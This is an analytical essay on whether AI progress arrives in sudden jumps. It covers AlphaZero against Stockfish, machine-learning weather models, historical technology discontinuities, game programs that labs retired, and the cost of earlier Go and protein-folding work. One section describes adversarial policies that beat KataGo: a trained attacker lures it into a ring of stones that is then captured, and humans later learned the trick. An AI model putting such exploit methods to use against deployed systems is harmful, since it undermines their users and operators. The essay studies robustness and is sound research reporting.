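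### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's opponent in 2017 was Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers had been improving since 2008. From 2013, the volunteers tested each proposed change over tens of thousands of games on donated computers, and Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first year of this testing. It evaluated positions with a formula that people had written and tuned, and searched about 70 million positions a second.

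AlphaZero replaced the formula with a neural network trained by self-play, as in AlphaGo Zero, which let it choose good moves while searching only 80,000 positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which has 13 authors, reports that AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs and passed Stockfish after four hours of training. Renting those TPUs for the full nine-hour run would have cost about $300,000 at $6.50 an hour each, the price of Google's next generation of TPU.

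In a 100-game match AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. A score of 64 percent implies a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 100 \text{ Elo points}$$

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reposted a complaint from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad objected that both programs had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of effort into making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them. He added that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish, with far more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quoted a similar objection to the time limit, and others thought Stockfish had too little memory.

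These were fair complaints, and DeepMind answered most of them a year later. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) describes a new 1,000-game match in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move and could divide the time as it liked. Stockfish ran in a configuration from the main computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 574.5 to 425.5. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish, and beat the old one with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The programs still ran on different kinds of chip, so nobody could say exactly how much of the lead was due to hardware.

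The fairer match implies a lead of 52 points, about half the original figure. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020. At that rate, AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of Stockfish 8, which was about a year old, so it was at most about a year ahead of trend. But from 2008 to 2016, when the list used the same test computer throughout, the top rating rose by only 16 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero was two to five years ahead of trend. Either way, its lead was much smaller than the roughly ten years estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

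Draws make AlphaZero's lead in chess look smaller than it was. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which, as Silver and colleagues note, compresses the rating scale. In shogi, or Japanese chess, where draws are rare, AlphaZero scored 91 percent against the champion program, which implies a lead of about 400 rating points. But draws also slow the rise in chess ratings over time, so converting the lead into years of progress at the recent rate removes some of the distortion.

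The contrast between chess and Go is good evidence for Christiano's claim, because the company, method and chips were almost the same but the amount of earlier work was very different. The comparison is imperfect, though. Silver and colleagues thought that chess arguably suited their type of network less well than Go did, and they wanted one program for several games, not the strongest possible chess player. Chess programs may also have been closer to perfect play than Go programs were, leaving any newcomer less to gain.

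### How the volunteers caught up

Volunteers soon built Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's method. It lost its first final of the main computer championship to Stockfish by one point, then won the next one in 2019. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a different kind of neural network, invented by shogi programmers, that ran quickly on ordinary processors. Stockfish has won every final of that championship since. In 2023 its developers removed the hand-written formula.

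The year-end leaders on the Swedish list show how little of this looks like a jump:

| Year | Leading program | Neural network | Rating | Gain on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Komodo 11 | no | 3,406 | 40 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | no | 3,502 | 96 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | no | 3,529 | 27 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | yes | 3,573 | 44 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | yes | 3,578 | 5 |
| 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | yes | 3,581 | 3 |

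The gain in the year neural networks arrived was below the long-run average. That gain understates the change, since Stockfish 12 reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. In each pair, the programs play the same opening twice, switching sides after the first game. AlphaZero never appeared on the list.

The largest jump on the list was in 2008, when the top rating rose by about 300 points in a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts this four years ahead of trend and attributes it partly to a faster test computer, which raised the average program by about 120 points. Most of the rest came from Rybka 3, which was developed by a very small independent team. So a crowded field can still jump a few years ahead of trend, and the jump doesn't have to come from a rich company.

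After more than forty years of work, there were also still large improvements to find in chess software. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994. Better software alone could therefore have replaced IBM's supercomputer three years before it beat him, though programmers needed later computers to find and test many of the improvements.

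### Weather forecasting

National weather agencies forecast by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and solving the equations of physics for each cell, a few minutes of weather at a time. Governments set up the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the 1970s, and others usually treat its model as the standard. For decades, forecasts gained about one day of useful range every ten years, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been a decade earlier. This progress took supercomputers, satellites and hundreds of specialists.

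The machine-learning teams trained networks on pairs of weather maps a few hours apart to predict the second map from the first, without solving the equations. To forecast ten days ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting point. The figures below come from the developers' papers, except for the costs, which are rough estimates based on public rental prices.

| Model | First released | Named authors | Training | Approximate rental cost |
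|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Keisler's model | February 2022 | 1 | 1 GPU for 5½ days | a few hundred dollars |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | November 2022 | 6 | 192 GPUs for 16 days, four times over | $740,000 to $880,000 |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | December 2022 | 18 | 32 TPUs for about 4 weeks | $70,000 |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 12 | 32 TPUs for 5 days | $16,000 |

Keisler's model came close to the agencies' accuracy on a coarse grid. Pangu-Weather could generally forecast more than ten hours further ahead than the European model with the same accuracy. GraphCast beat the European model on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is, beat the European Centre's equivalent system on 97 percent of targets.

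The gain in accuracy was modest when measured in years, although these results look like a serious exception to the rule that well-funded fields don't jump. At the old rate of a day per decade, ten hours is a little over four years of progress. Huawei's team tested Pangu-Weather on 2018 weather, against the European Centre's forecasts from that year, and published in late 2022. By then the old trend would have produced almost the same gain. The true lead was probably larger than this suggests, because some of the agencies' progress since 2018 came from better starting data, which would have helped Pangu-Weather too.

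The gain in speed was much larger. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, while the physical model needs a supercomputer. On any plausible trend, reducing the computing needed per forecast by this much would have taken decades. But the new models had coarser grids than the European model, and the early versions tended to blur extreme weather, because a network trained to minimise its average error does best by predicting something in the middle of the possible outcomes.

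None of these teams could have succeeded without the agencies. Their models were trained on ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the whole atmosphere that the European Centre made by feeding decades of old observations through its physical model. Their forecasts also start from the agencies' estimate of current weather. The training costs in the table therefore leave out nearly all of the investment behind the results, much as the $8,000 for the Stratego program Ataraxos leaves out the research it built on.

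The agencies adopted the method quickly. In February 2025 the European Centre put its own machine-learning model into daily use, and in July it added a version that produces many forecasts. The Centre runs both alongside its physical model, which it still needs for the starting conditions.

Weather forecasting had plenty of money and people before 2022, but few of its researchers were training large neural networks. AlQuraishi found something similar in protein structure prediction. In both fields, the existing researchers had spent decades collecting data, and a newcomer applied a skill to it that most of them lacked. The claim that entrants jump ahead because a field has few researchers would not have predicted either case.

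### Ten jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 trends (38 by its later count), from bridge lengths to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The jump sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' fuller account.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Possible explanation |
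|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 | unclear; four taller pyramids soon followed |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | a new technology replaced ships |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 | one engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | the first cable had failed within weeks |
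| Paris Gun, First World War | altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | about 350 | aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 | a busy crossing and a new design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | new physics and massive spending |
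| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 | rockets finally had the range |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | a surprising class of material |

Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into improving them. Some of these jumps fit that idea. Guns that could fire a shell 25 miles up had probably been possible for some time, but nobody had much reason to build them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea, and it lost money for years.

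Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a surge in spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But physicists had also just discovered a source of energy much denser than any chemical explosive, and a chain reaction works only above a critical mass. The same spending in 1900 would not have produced such a jump. The case is awkward for Christiano because weapons were among the best-funded technologies in the world. He accepts it as the outer limit of what is plausible, and points out that the first bombs were not a huge improvement in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts also found no clear jump on that measure.

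The two Atlantic crossings show another way a busy field can jump. Shipping companies had competed for the fastest passage for about eighty years, and their ships improved gradually. Aircraft were improving faster but could not cross the ocean. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, all the speed they had gained since 1903 showed up in the crossing record at once. Only someone watching aircraft could have predicted this jump.

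The best statistical support for the neglect claim is indirect. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they measured what people were trying to achieve. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. Trends in measures close to a product's purpose averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps exceeded a century. We would expect this pattern if sustained effort smooths progress. But the second group had only six trends, and much of the first group concerns the sizes of objects, which one determined builder can change at will.

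These rates don't apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps accounted for only 14 percent of total progress on average. Image recognition, the only AI trend in the study apart from chess, had no jump of ten years or more.

### Where does a field end?

Critics of Christiano's claim object that its predictions depend on how a field is defined. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many had worked on balloons and airships. Someone could therefore call the field neglected or crowded by choosing whether to include balloons and airships. Similarly, many people worked on weather forecasting in 2021, but almost no one was doing it with large neural networks.

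An exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano in late 2021 shows why this question is hard to answer. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. Yudkowsky thought at first that this refuted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had worked on similar methods. Christiano replied that few people had tried to learn the games from so little play, and that the previous two years had brought roughly twofold and fourfold improvements. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had to either say his theory ruled out such jumps or find an excuse for them.

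Christiano answered that, on his view, jumps are more or less likely but never impossible. He said the probability depends on how fast a measure was already improving, how many people had been working directly on it, and how large the new project is. This answer is useful because a researcher can record all three before the result is known, although someone still has to judge who was working "directly" on the measure.

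He also suggested a boundary that is harder to move. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task that people care a lot about, however broadly someone defines the task. He thinks this happens sometimes but accounts for a small share of progress, and AI Impacts' 14 percent is consistent with that. By this standard, the Wright brothers are not a counterexample, because their first aircraft was much worse than existing transport at almost everything.

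Christiano's explanation is that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. When little is at stake, nobody notices the new approach until it pulls ahead, but when a lot is at stake, people see it improving and invest heavily before it overtakes the old one. Weather forecasting only partly fits this explanation. The early neural networks were worse than the agencies' models, and their progress was public, but teams of six and eighteen people overtook the European model before anyone had spent more than a tiny fraction of the agencies' budgets on the new method. This is the strongest case against Christiano among the recent AI examples, even if the lead in accuracy was only a few years.

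### Do jumps keep people away?

The other objection is that jumps are more common in small fields because fields that advance in jumps stay small. If a field offers many small, profitable improvements, ordinary researchers can make a living from it and many will join. If it offers only a few very large steps, most people who try will fail, so few will stay. Adding people to such a field would make the big steps come sooner without making them smaller.

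Part of this comes from measuring jumps in years of progress, since more effort can speed up a field and make the same discovery worth fewer years. A discovery that adds 400 Elo points would be worth eight years in a field that gains 50 points a year, but only four if twice as many people raised the pace to 100. This doesn't explain the difference between chess and Go, however. Go programs had been improving faster than chess programs, at about 200 points a year against 54, which should have made DeepMind's lead in Go look smaller.

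Christiano has a partial reply. He expects many people to work on anything obviously valuable, whether or not the steps are easy. Chess and weather forecasting fit this view, since chess had prestige and a market, and forecasts save lives and money. He also argued that if progress came in a few unpredictable leaps, the same pattern should be common in energy, rockets and semiconductors, and he doesn't think it is.

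The history of computer Go is the best evidence against the reversed explanation. Only a handful of people worked on it, yet programs had gained about a stone a year for decades, so there were plenty of small steps to take. The field stayed small because strong Go programs had little commercial value. Protein structure prediction supports the critics more. It was important enough to attract more than a hundred researchers, but scores on the hardest targets barely moved for ten years.

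## What happened to measured progress after the labs left?

Deep Blue, AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar all stopped playing in public within a year and a half of their most famous wins. Their makers left when the results looked best, so charts of progress in these games tend to end right after a steep rise.

### Why they stopped

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. By October IBM had refused him a third match and put the machine to work on financial and medical data. *Blue funk*, a magazine chess column by Keene (1997), quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Kasparov protested that each side had won one match and that IBM was behaving like an investor cashing in. IBM had little to gain from playing again. Keene cites estimates that the match had already brought it $200 million worth of publicity for a prize fund of $1.1 million.

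DeepMind retired AlphaGo on 27 May 2017, at the end of the event in China where it beat Ke Jie. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) called those games the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program. They wrote that the team would move on to general algorithms that might help with disease, energy use and new materials, and hoped other developers would "pick up the baton" in Go. DeepMind kept working on Go for a while. That October, Fortune reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten an older version of AlphaGo by 100 games to nil, but no professional ever played AlphaGo Zero in a public match.

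OpenAI (2019) retired OpenAI Five on 15 April 2019, two days after it beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI gave no direct reason and promised more research on the game. Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, also expected further Dota projects. AlphaStar had no farewell match, and its competitive record ends in autumn 2019, with a paper in Nature on 30 October and some informal games at a Blizzard convention a few days later.

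### What the last results left out

| Program | Last public games | What they left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | May 1997, six games against Kasparov | whether it would win a longer match |
| AlphaGo | May 2017, three games against Ke Jie | whether people could find a weakness with practice |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019, OG and then the public | most of the game's characters |
| AlphaStar | autumn 2019, online and at a convention | a formal match with the best player on fair terms |

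When a laboratory stops after a win, its last result also looks better than it should. If two equal players draw half their games, as Deep Blue and Kasparov did in the rematch, each has about a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match. Over both matches Kasparov scored 6½ points out of 12, although he faced a weaker machine in the first. A longer match, which IBM might have lost, could have settled which player was stronger.

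The gap is widest in Dota 2. Each player controls one "hero" from a pool of more than a hundred, and OpenAI Five could play with only 17 of them. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* noted that the match against OG also barred certain items. OpenAI had seen very little slowdown in training when it went from 5 heroes to 18, and expected the same with more. It then spent several weeks training with up to 25. OpenAI Five reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, but it wasn't improving fast enough to play them at a professional level in time for the match. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, that the training games were badly matched, or that the new heroes needed more training time, but it retired the program before finding out.

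OpenAI ran one useful test before leaving the field. For four days it let anyone play OpenAI Five online, partly to learn whether people could find a reliable way to beat it, as they had with OpenAI's earlier one-on-one program. According to Player.One, OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games, or 99.4 percent, which implies a little over 40 losses. That record is impressive, but four days is a short time to look for a weakness.

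AlphaStar left a smaller gap. It won 5–0 under generous conditions and only as Protoss, one of the game's three races, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that the later, more restricted version placed in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 European players, so about 135 people in that region could still have been at or above its level. Small differences in wording can hide this gap. In his summary, Korzekwa ends the 21-year crossing of the human range at "high professional" level, but his table labels the same period "Beginner to superhuman".

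It is unclear how well any current program would do against the best players of either game under full rules and fair conditions. The best-known results in both still date from 2019. A new team can't find out by playing the old champion programs, because neither DeepMind nor OpenAI left a version that others can play against. It would have to persuade top professionals to play a proper match, and it could no longer expect the publicity that the two laboratories got for being first.

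### Chess and Go carried on

IBM's departure hardly affected measured progress in computer chess, because companies and hobbyists were already building programs and the Swedish list continued to publish their ratings. Volunteers are still making progress. The developers of Stockfish report that version 18 is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses.

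In Go, other developers continued the work. David Wu's earlier training runs for KataGo ended in June 2020, and a public run using volunteers' graphics chips began that November. By 2026, KataGo's website listed 1,413 contributors, 95 million training games and 944 successive networks, though the 15 most active contributors had produced about 62 percent of the data. Companies are also still involved. With support from a firm called ZhiziGo, one contributor trained strong new networks that the project released in March and April 2026, and the later one became the strongest with a reliable rating.

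These ratings show that Go programs kept improving, but they can't be combined with DeepMind's ratings into a single series. KataGo's networks play only each other, which may inflate the gaps between their ratings. They also examine the same number of positions per move regardless of how long that takes, which favours large, slow networks. According to the website, each doubling of speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that takes twice as long per position could be rated that much above its practical strength.

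A 2026 match gives good reason to doubt that ratings from games between programs measure the programs' lead over human players. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo Zero was already some 1,700 points above Lee Sedol, or more than seven stones. But Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap and extra time, which Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes as an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Three games prove little, though, and professionals have learned a lot from AI since 2016.

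### How a weak player beat KataGo

People had used KataGo to practise and analyse games for three years before anyone published a reliable way to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the network's internals.

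The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another.

This attack found a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50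 games.

Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily. Elo ratings can't represent this. A 97.3 percent score against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it, and KataGo is far above every professional, all of whom are far above the amateurs. The chain of comparisons that dates superhuman Go to 2017 assumes that such circles are rare. They probably are rare in ordinary play, since nobody had run into this one, but the chain doesn't measure performance against an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

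Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other strong programs. Nobody can try it on AlphaGo, which is retired, but Wang and colleagues cite a separate study in which an attacker won 65 percent of games against a private replica of AlphaZero.

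The weakness probably went unnoticed for so long because few people had a reason to pay for the search. Training the ring attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, which would cost $130,000 to $160,000 at the rental prices used earlier for KataGo. That is several times what Wu's 19-day run would have cost, but the training used only about 14 percent as much computing as had gone into KataGo by 2022. The search was also possible only because KataGo was public.

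### Did the defences hold?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again, in 47 percent of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was bad at recognising large shapes. The table gives the results for attackers trained against each finished defence. These attackers all used some version of the ring.

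| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A separate attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games with a completely different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and the rules then barred it from recapturing. That attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

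The defences helped. Attackers that were no longer learning were easy to block, and a fresh attacker trained against the nine-round version won only 4 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But none of the defended programs was as reliable as a human, who can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, the method that made Go programs stronger than the best humans, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose.

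This work remained after Go programs appeared to have crossed the full range of human ability. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie is a fair end date for that crossing in ordinary playing strength. But Go programs had still not passed humans in reliability against a determined opponent by mid-2024, seven years later.

### Laboratories return to games

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025 to test general-purpose language models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that models were close to perfect scores on some older tests, and that the answers to others might have been in their training data. Games have a clear winner and get harder as the opponents improve.

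Eight models played in the opening chess event, and OpenAI's o3 won. According to Chessdom, they received the position as text and had no tools and no help avoiding illegal moves. Google wrote that a specialised chess program like Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every one of them "without a doubt".

In February 2026 Game Arena added two-player no-limit poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to work out who is secretly on the other side. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, and were well ahead of the previous Gemini generation at chess. Google was leading a contest that it helps to run, though the code for the games is public, which makes the results easier to check. Laboratories have released newer models since, so those standings are already old.

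Game Arena starts a new record rather than extending the old one. A single line through Deep Blue and Gemini 3 would show AI getting worse at chess after 1997. The models in Game Arena also play each other, so their ratings alone don't show where they fall in the human range. A laboratory could produce another sudden jump just by deciding to train a general model intensively on chess.

### Reading a chart with entries and exits

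Go ratings show how much a lab's entry and exit can distort an average rate of progress. A straight line from the best program of October 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 rises by 640 points a year. But the old trend was about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's versions gained about 1,000 a year in the last two years of that period, so the average doesn't describe progress in either the neglected field or the funded one. Readers of such a chart should mark when the entrant arrived and left, and calculate a separate rate for each period.

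If a line on a progress chart stops in 2019, the reader should leave the following years blank, since there is no evidence for either a flat line or a continued climb. For measuring progress after a lab leaves, a series that someone else maintains, such as the Swedish chess list, is more useful than the lab's own ratings, even if it omits the most famous program.

It also helps to write the conditions next to the last data point. Beating the world champions at Dota 2 with 17 heroes is a different achievement from mastering the game, and a chart that separated the two would show the first as achieved and the second as still open. The number of games played also matters, especially if the laboratory could choose when to stop.

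New tests could avoid some of these problems by running continuously. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Lanctot (2026) warns that a one-time game benchmark goes stale as models and rules change, and proposes a system that keeps rating language models across ten games. To reduce costs, the system concentrates on games between models whose order is still uncertain, which saved about 62 percent of the games. Lower running costs make a measure more likely to survive after its sponsor loses interest.

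## Would earlier investment have brought the results sooner?

If these fields were slow because nobody paid for them, the same money spent earlier should have produced the same results earlier. A rough way to check is to list what a result needed (affordable chips, data, ideas, and people able to use them), find which became available last, and consider whether spending in that field would have made it available sooner. If Go programs were held back by a shortage of engineers, a rich company could have hired them in 2005, but a bigger Go budget would have helped much less if the missing piece was a discovery in image recognition.

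AlphaGo Zero was roughly ten years ahead of trend, so at the old pace superhuman Go might have taken until the late 2020s. But this doesn't mean DeepMind could have built the program ten years earlier, in 2007.

The method is also biased toward early dates, because someone who knows the finished recipe can date its ingredients and forget how long people took to learn that those were the right ones. Its dates are therefore the earliest possible.

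### The price of a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the best program to price because David Wu recorded what he used. His 19-day run had at most 28 V100 graphics chips, so it took at most 12,768 GPU-hours (28 × 24 × 19). At Google's 2018 price of $2.48 an hour (Feldman, 2018, *Google Expands Its GPU Cloud Options*), the run would cost at most about $32,000.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that the computing a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years. The same run in an earlier year $t$ would therefore have cost about

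$$\$32{,}000 \times 2^{(2018-t)/2.46}$$

This reaches $1 million in about 2006 and $10 million in about 1998. Epoch AI's fastest doubling time, 2.07 years for the chips that machine-learning researchers used, gives 2008 and 2001. Its slowest, 2.95 years for each month's best-value chips, gives 2003 and 1994.

These dates are probably too early. Epoch AI's trend is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 performs 15.7 trillion operations a second. The V100 also has "tensor cores", circuits designed for neural networks, which raise that to 125 trillion. If KataGo's run got the full benefit of them, chips without them would have needed eight times as long as the trend implies. Eightfold is three doublings, so the dates could be too early by up to a little over seven years. The error is probably smaller, since *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances* (Feldman, 2017)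 reports that in Nvidia's own demonstrations the V100 ran real deep-learning programs only three times as fast as the chip before it.

| Year | Cost of KataGo's run, by the trend | With the full tensor-core correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| 2010 | $300,000 | $2.4m |
| 2007 | $700,000 | $5.6m |
| 2005 | $1.2m | $10m |
| 2000 | $5m | $40m |

A budget of $1 million would thus have become enough at some point between 2006 and 2013, and a budget of $10 million between 1998 and 2005. The dates before 2006 are outside Epoch AI's data. They are also unrealistic for graphics chips, because CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on them, did not exist until 2007.

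A real project also has to pay for experiments and mistakes before the final run. Jane Street describes the 19-day run as KataGo's second, after a one-week run that had needed major bug fixes. If the experiments cost ten times as much as the final run, a team with $10 million would have had to wait until the final run cost about $1 million, which again would have happened sometime between 2006 and 2013.

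The choice of program matters even more than the budget. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which used DeepMind's published method without Wu's improvements, needed about fifty times as much computing as Wu's main run, a difference equal to nearly 14 years of progress in chips. A run like ELF's cost about $1.6 million in 2018. By the trend, $10 million would have bought one from about 2012, or with the full correction, only from 2017, when the V100 arrived. Wu also found that two-day test runs reached roughly the strength of human professionals with about a tenth of the main run's computing. Later KataGo networks cost much more to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that the one they attacked in 2022 had taken at least 15,881 V100-days, or about $950,000 at Google's 2018 price.

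So a well-funded team could have afforded the chips for a superhuman Go program by about 2010, if it had already known how to write KataGo.

### When the ideas arrived

That is a very large condition. Wu's paper and its references make it possible to date most of what he relied on.

| Idea | Date | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A test for stones that can never be captured | 1976 | Go |
| Learning to judge positions through self-play | early 1990s | backgammon |
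| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | Go |
| Deep networks that predict expert moves | 2014 | Go, using methods from image recognition |
| Much deeper "residual" networks, which are easier to train | 2015–16 | image recognition |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well as one's own move | 2015–16 | Facebook's Go program |
| Training a network on the results of its own search | 2017 | AlphaGo Zero |
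| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 2018 | the Go program CGI |
| Searching deeply on only some moves | 2019 | KataGo |

A funded team in 2005 would have started without Monte Carlo tree search, and might have spent years improving hand-written rules for judging positions, the usual approach. But a team of twenty would probably have found or copied the new search quickly, since Rémi Coulom used it in his own program a year later without a large team. The team could also have supplied the Go knowledge that KataGo uses, such as how to recognise a "ladder", a common way of capturing stones. Wu found that removing this kind of knowledge made training take about 1.55 times as long.

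A Go team in 2010 would have had Monte Carlo search, programmable graphics chips and a large archive of human games, but little reason to bet on deep networks. Researchers had used convolutional networks, the type in AlphaGo and KataGo, since the late 1980s, but most people did not believe that very deep ones were worth training until 2012, when one won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A manager with $10 million in 2010 could easily have spent it on running Crazy Stone on a bigger computer.

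The delay was clearer after 2012. The first strong networks for Go appeared in December 2014, two years after the image-recognition result. DeepMind had a program at Lee Sedol's level by March 2016, about two years after it took up the game. If a team of DeepMind's size had already been working on Go in 2012, it could have tried deep networks at once and might have beaten a top professional in 2014 or 2015. Earlier investment would therefore quite likely have saved one or two years. To save much more than that, the Go team would have had to discover for itself that deep networks worked.

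### How early were there enough protein structures?

AlphaFold needed measured protein structures to learn from, and a program can't generate those through self-play as it can games of Go. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 1,000 entries in the early 1990s and about 10,000 by 1999, then passed 50,000 in 2008 and 100,000 in 2014. More money would have filled it faster, but each structure took laboratory work, so the data were by far the most expensive ingredient to speed up.

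AlphaFold 2 may not have needed most of its training data. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) trained their open copy of AlphaFold 2 on random samples of its usual data. They measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the distances between nearby parts of the predicted protein with the real distances. The network peaked at 0.83 when trained on all of the roughly 132,000 distinct protein chains. It passed 0.81 with 10,000 chains, or 7.6 percent of the data, and reached 0.64 with 1,000, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018.

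The last comparison makes the small sample look better than it should. The 0.64 comes from a different set of test proteins, from CAMEO, a continuous public test, and AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that CAMEO's targets are often not difficult enough. Ahdritz and colleagues also warn that networks trained so briefly miss the rarer structural elements. The 10,000-chain result is more convincing because it comes from the same test as the full run's result and is very close to it.

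OpenFold's training data run to the end of 2021, when the archive had roughly 185,000 entries. If earlier entries yielded distinct chains in the same proportion, 10,000 chains would take about 14,000 entries, a number the archive reached around 2000. But a random sample of today's archive is more varied than the archive of 2000 was, and variety matters. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept only a tenth of the known topologies (broad types of fold), a network trained on the remaining 6,400 chains did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. A date between 2000 and 2008 is therefore a safer estimate, and even 2008 is ten years before AlphaFold 1.

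Chips were not the obstacle either, at least for a single run. OpenFold reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, 3 percent of the full run's 50,000. *OpenProteinSet* (2023), which describes the training data, reports that the full run used 44 A100s, the Nvidia chip that followed the V100. At $3 per GPU-hour, the short run costs $4,500 and the full run $150,000. Ten years earlier, by Epoch AI's trend, the short run would have cost about $75,000, or perhaps $600,000 after a tensor-core correction like the one for KataGo, which a drug company could easily have afforded.

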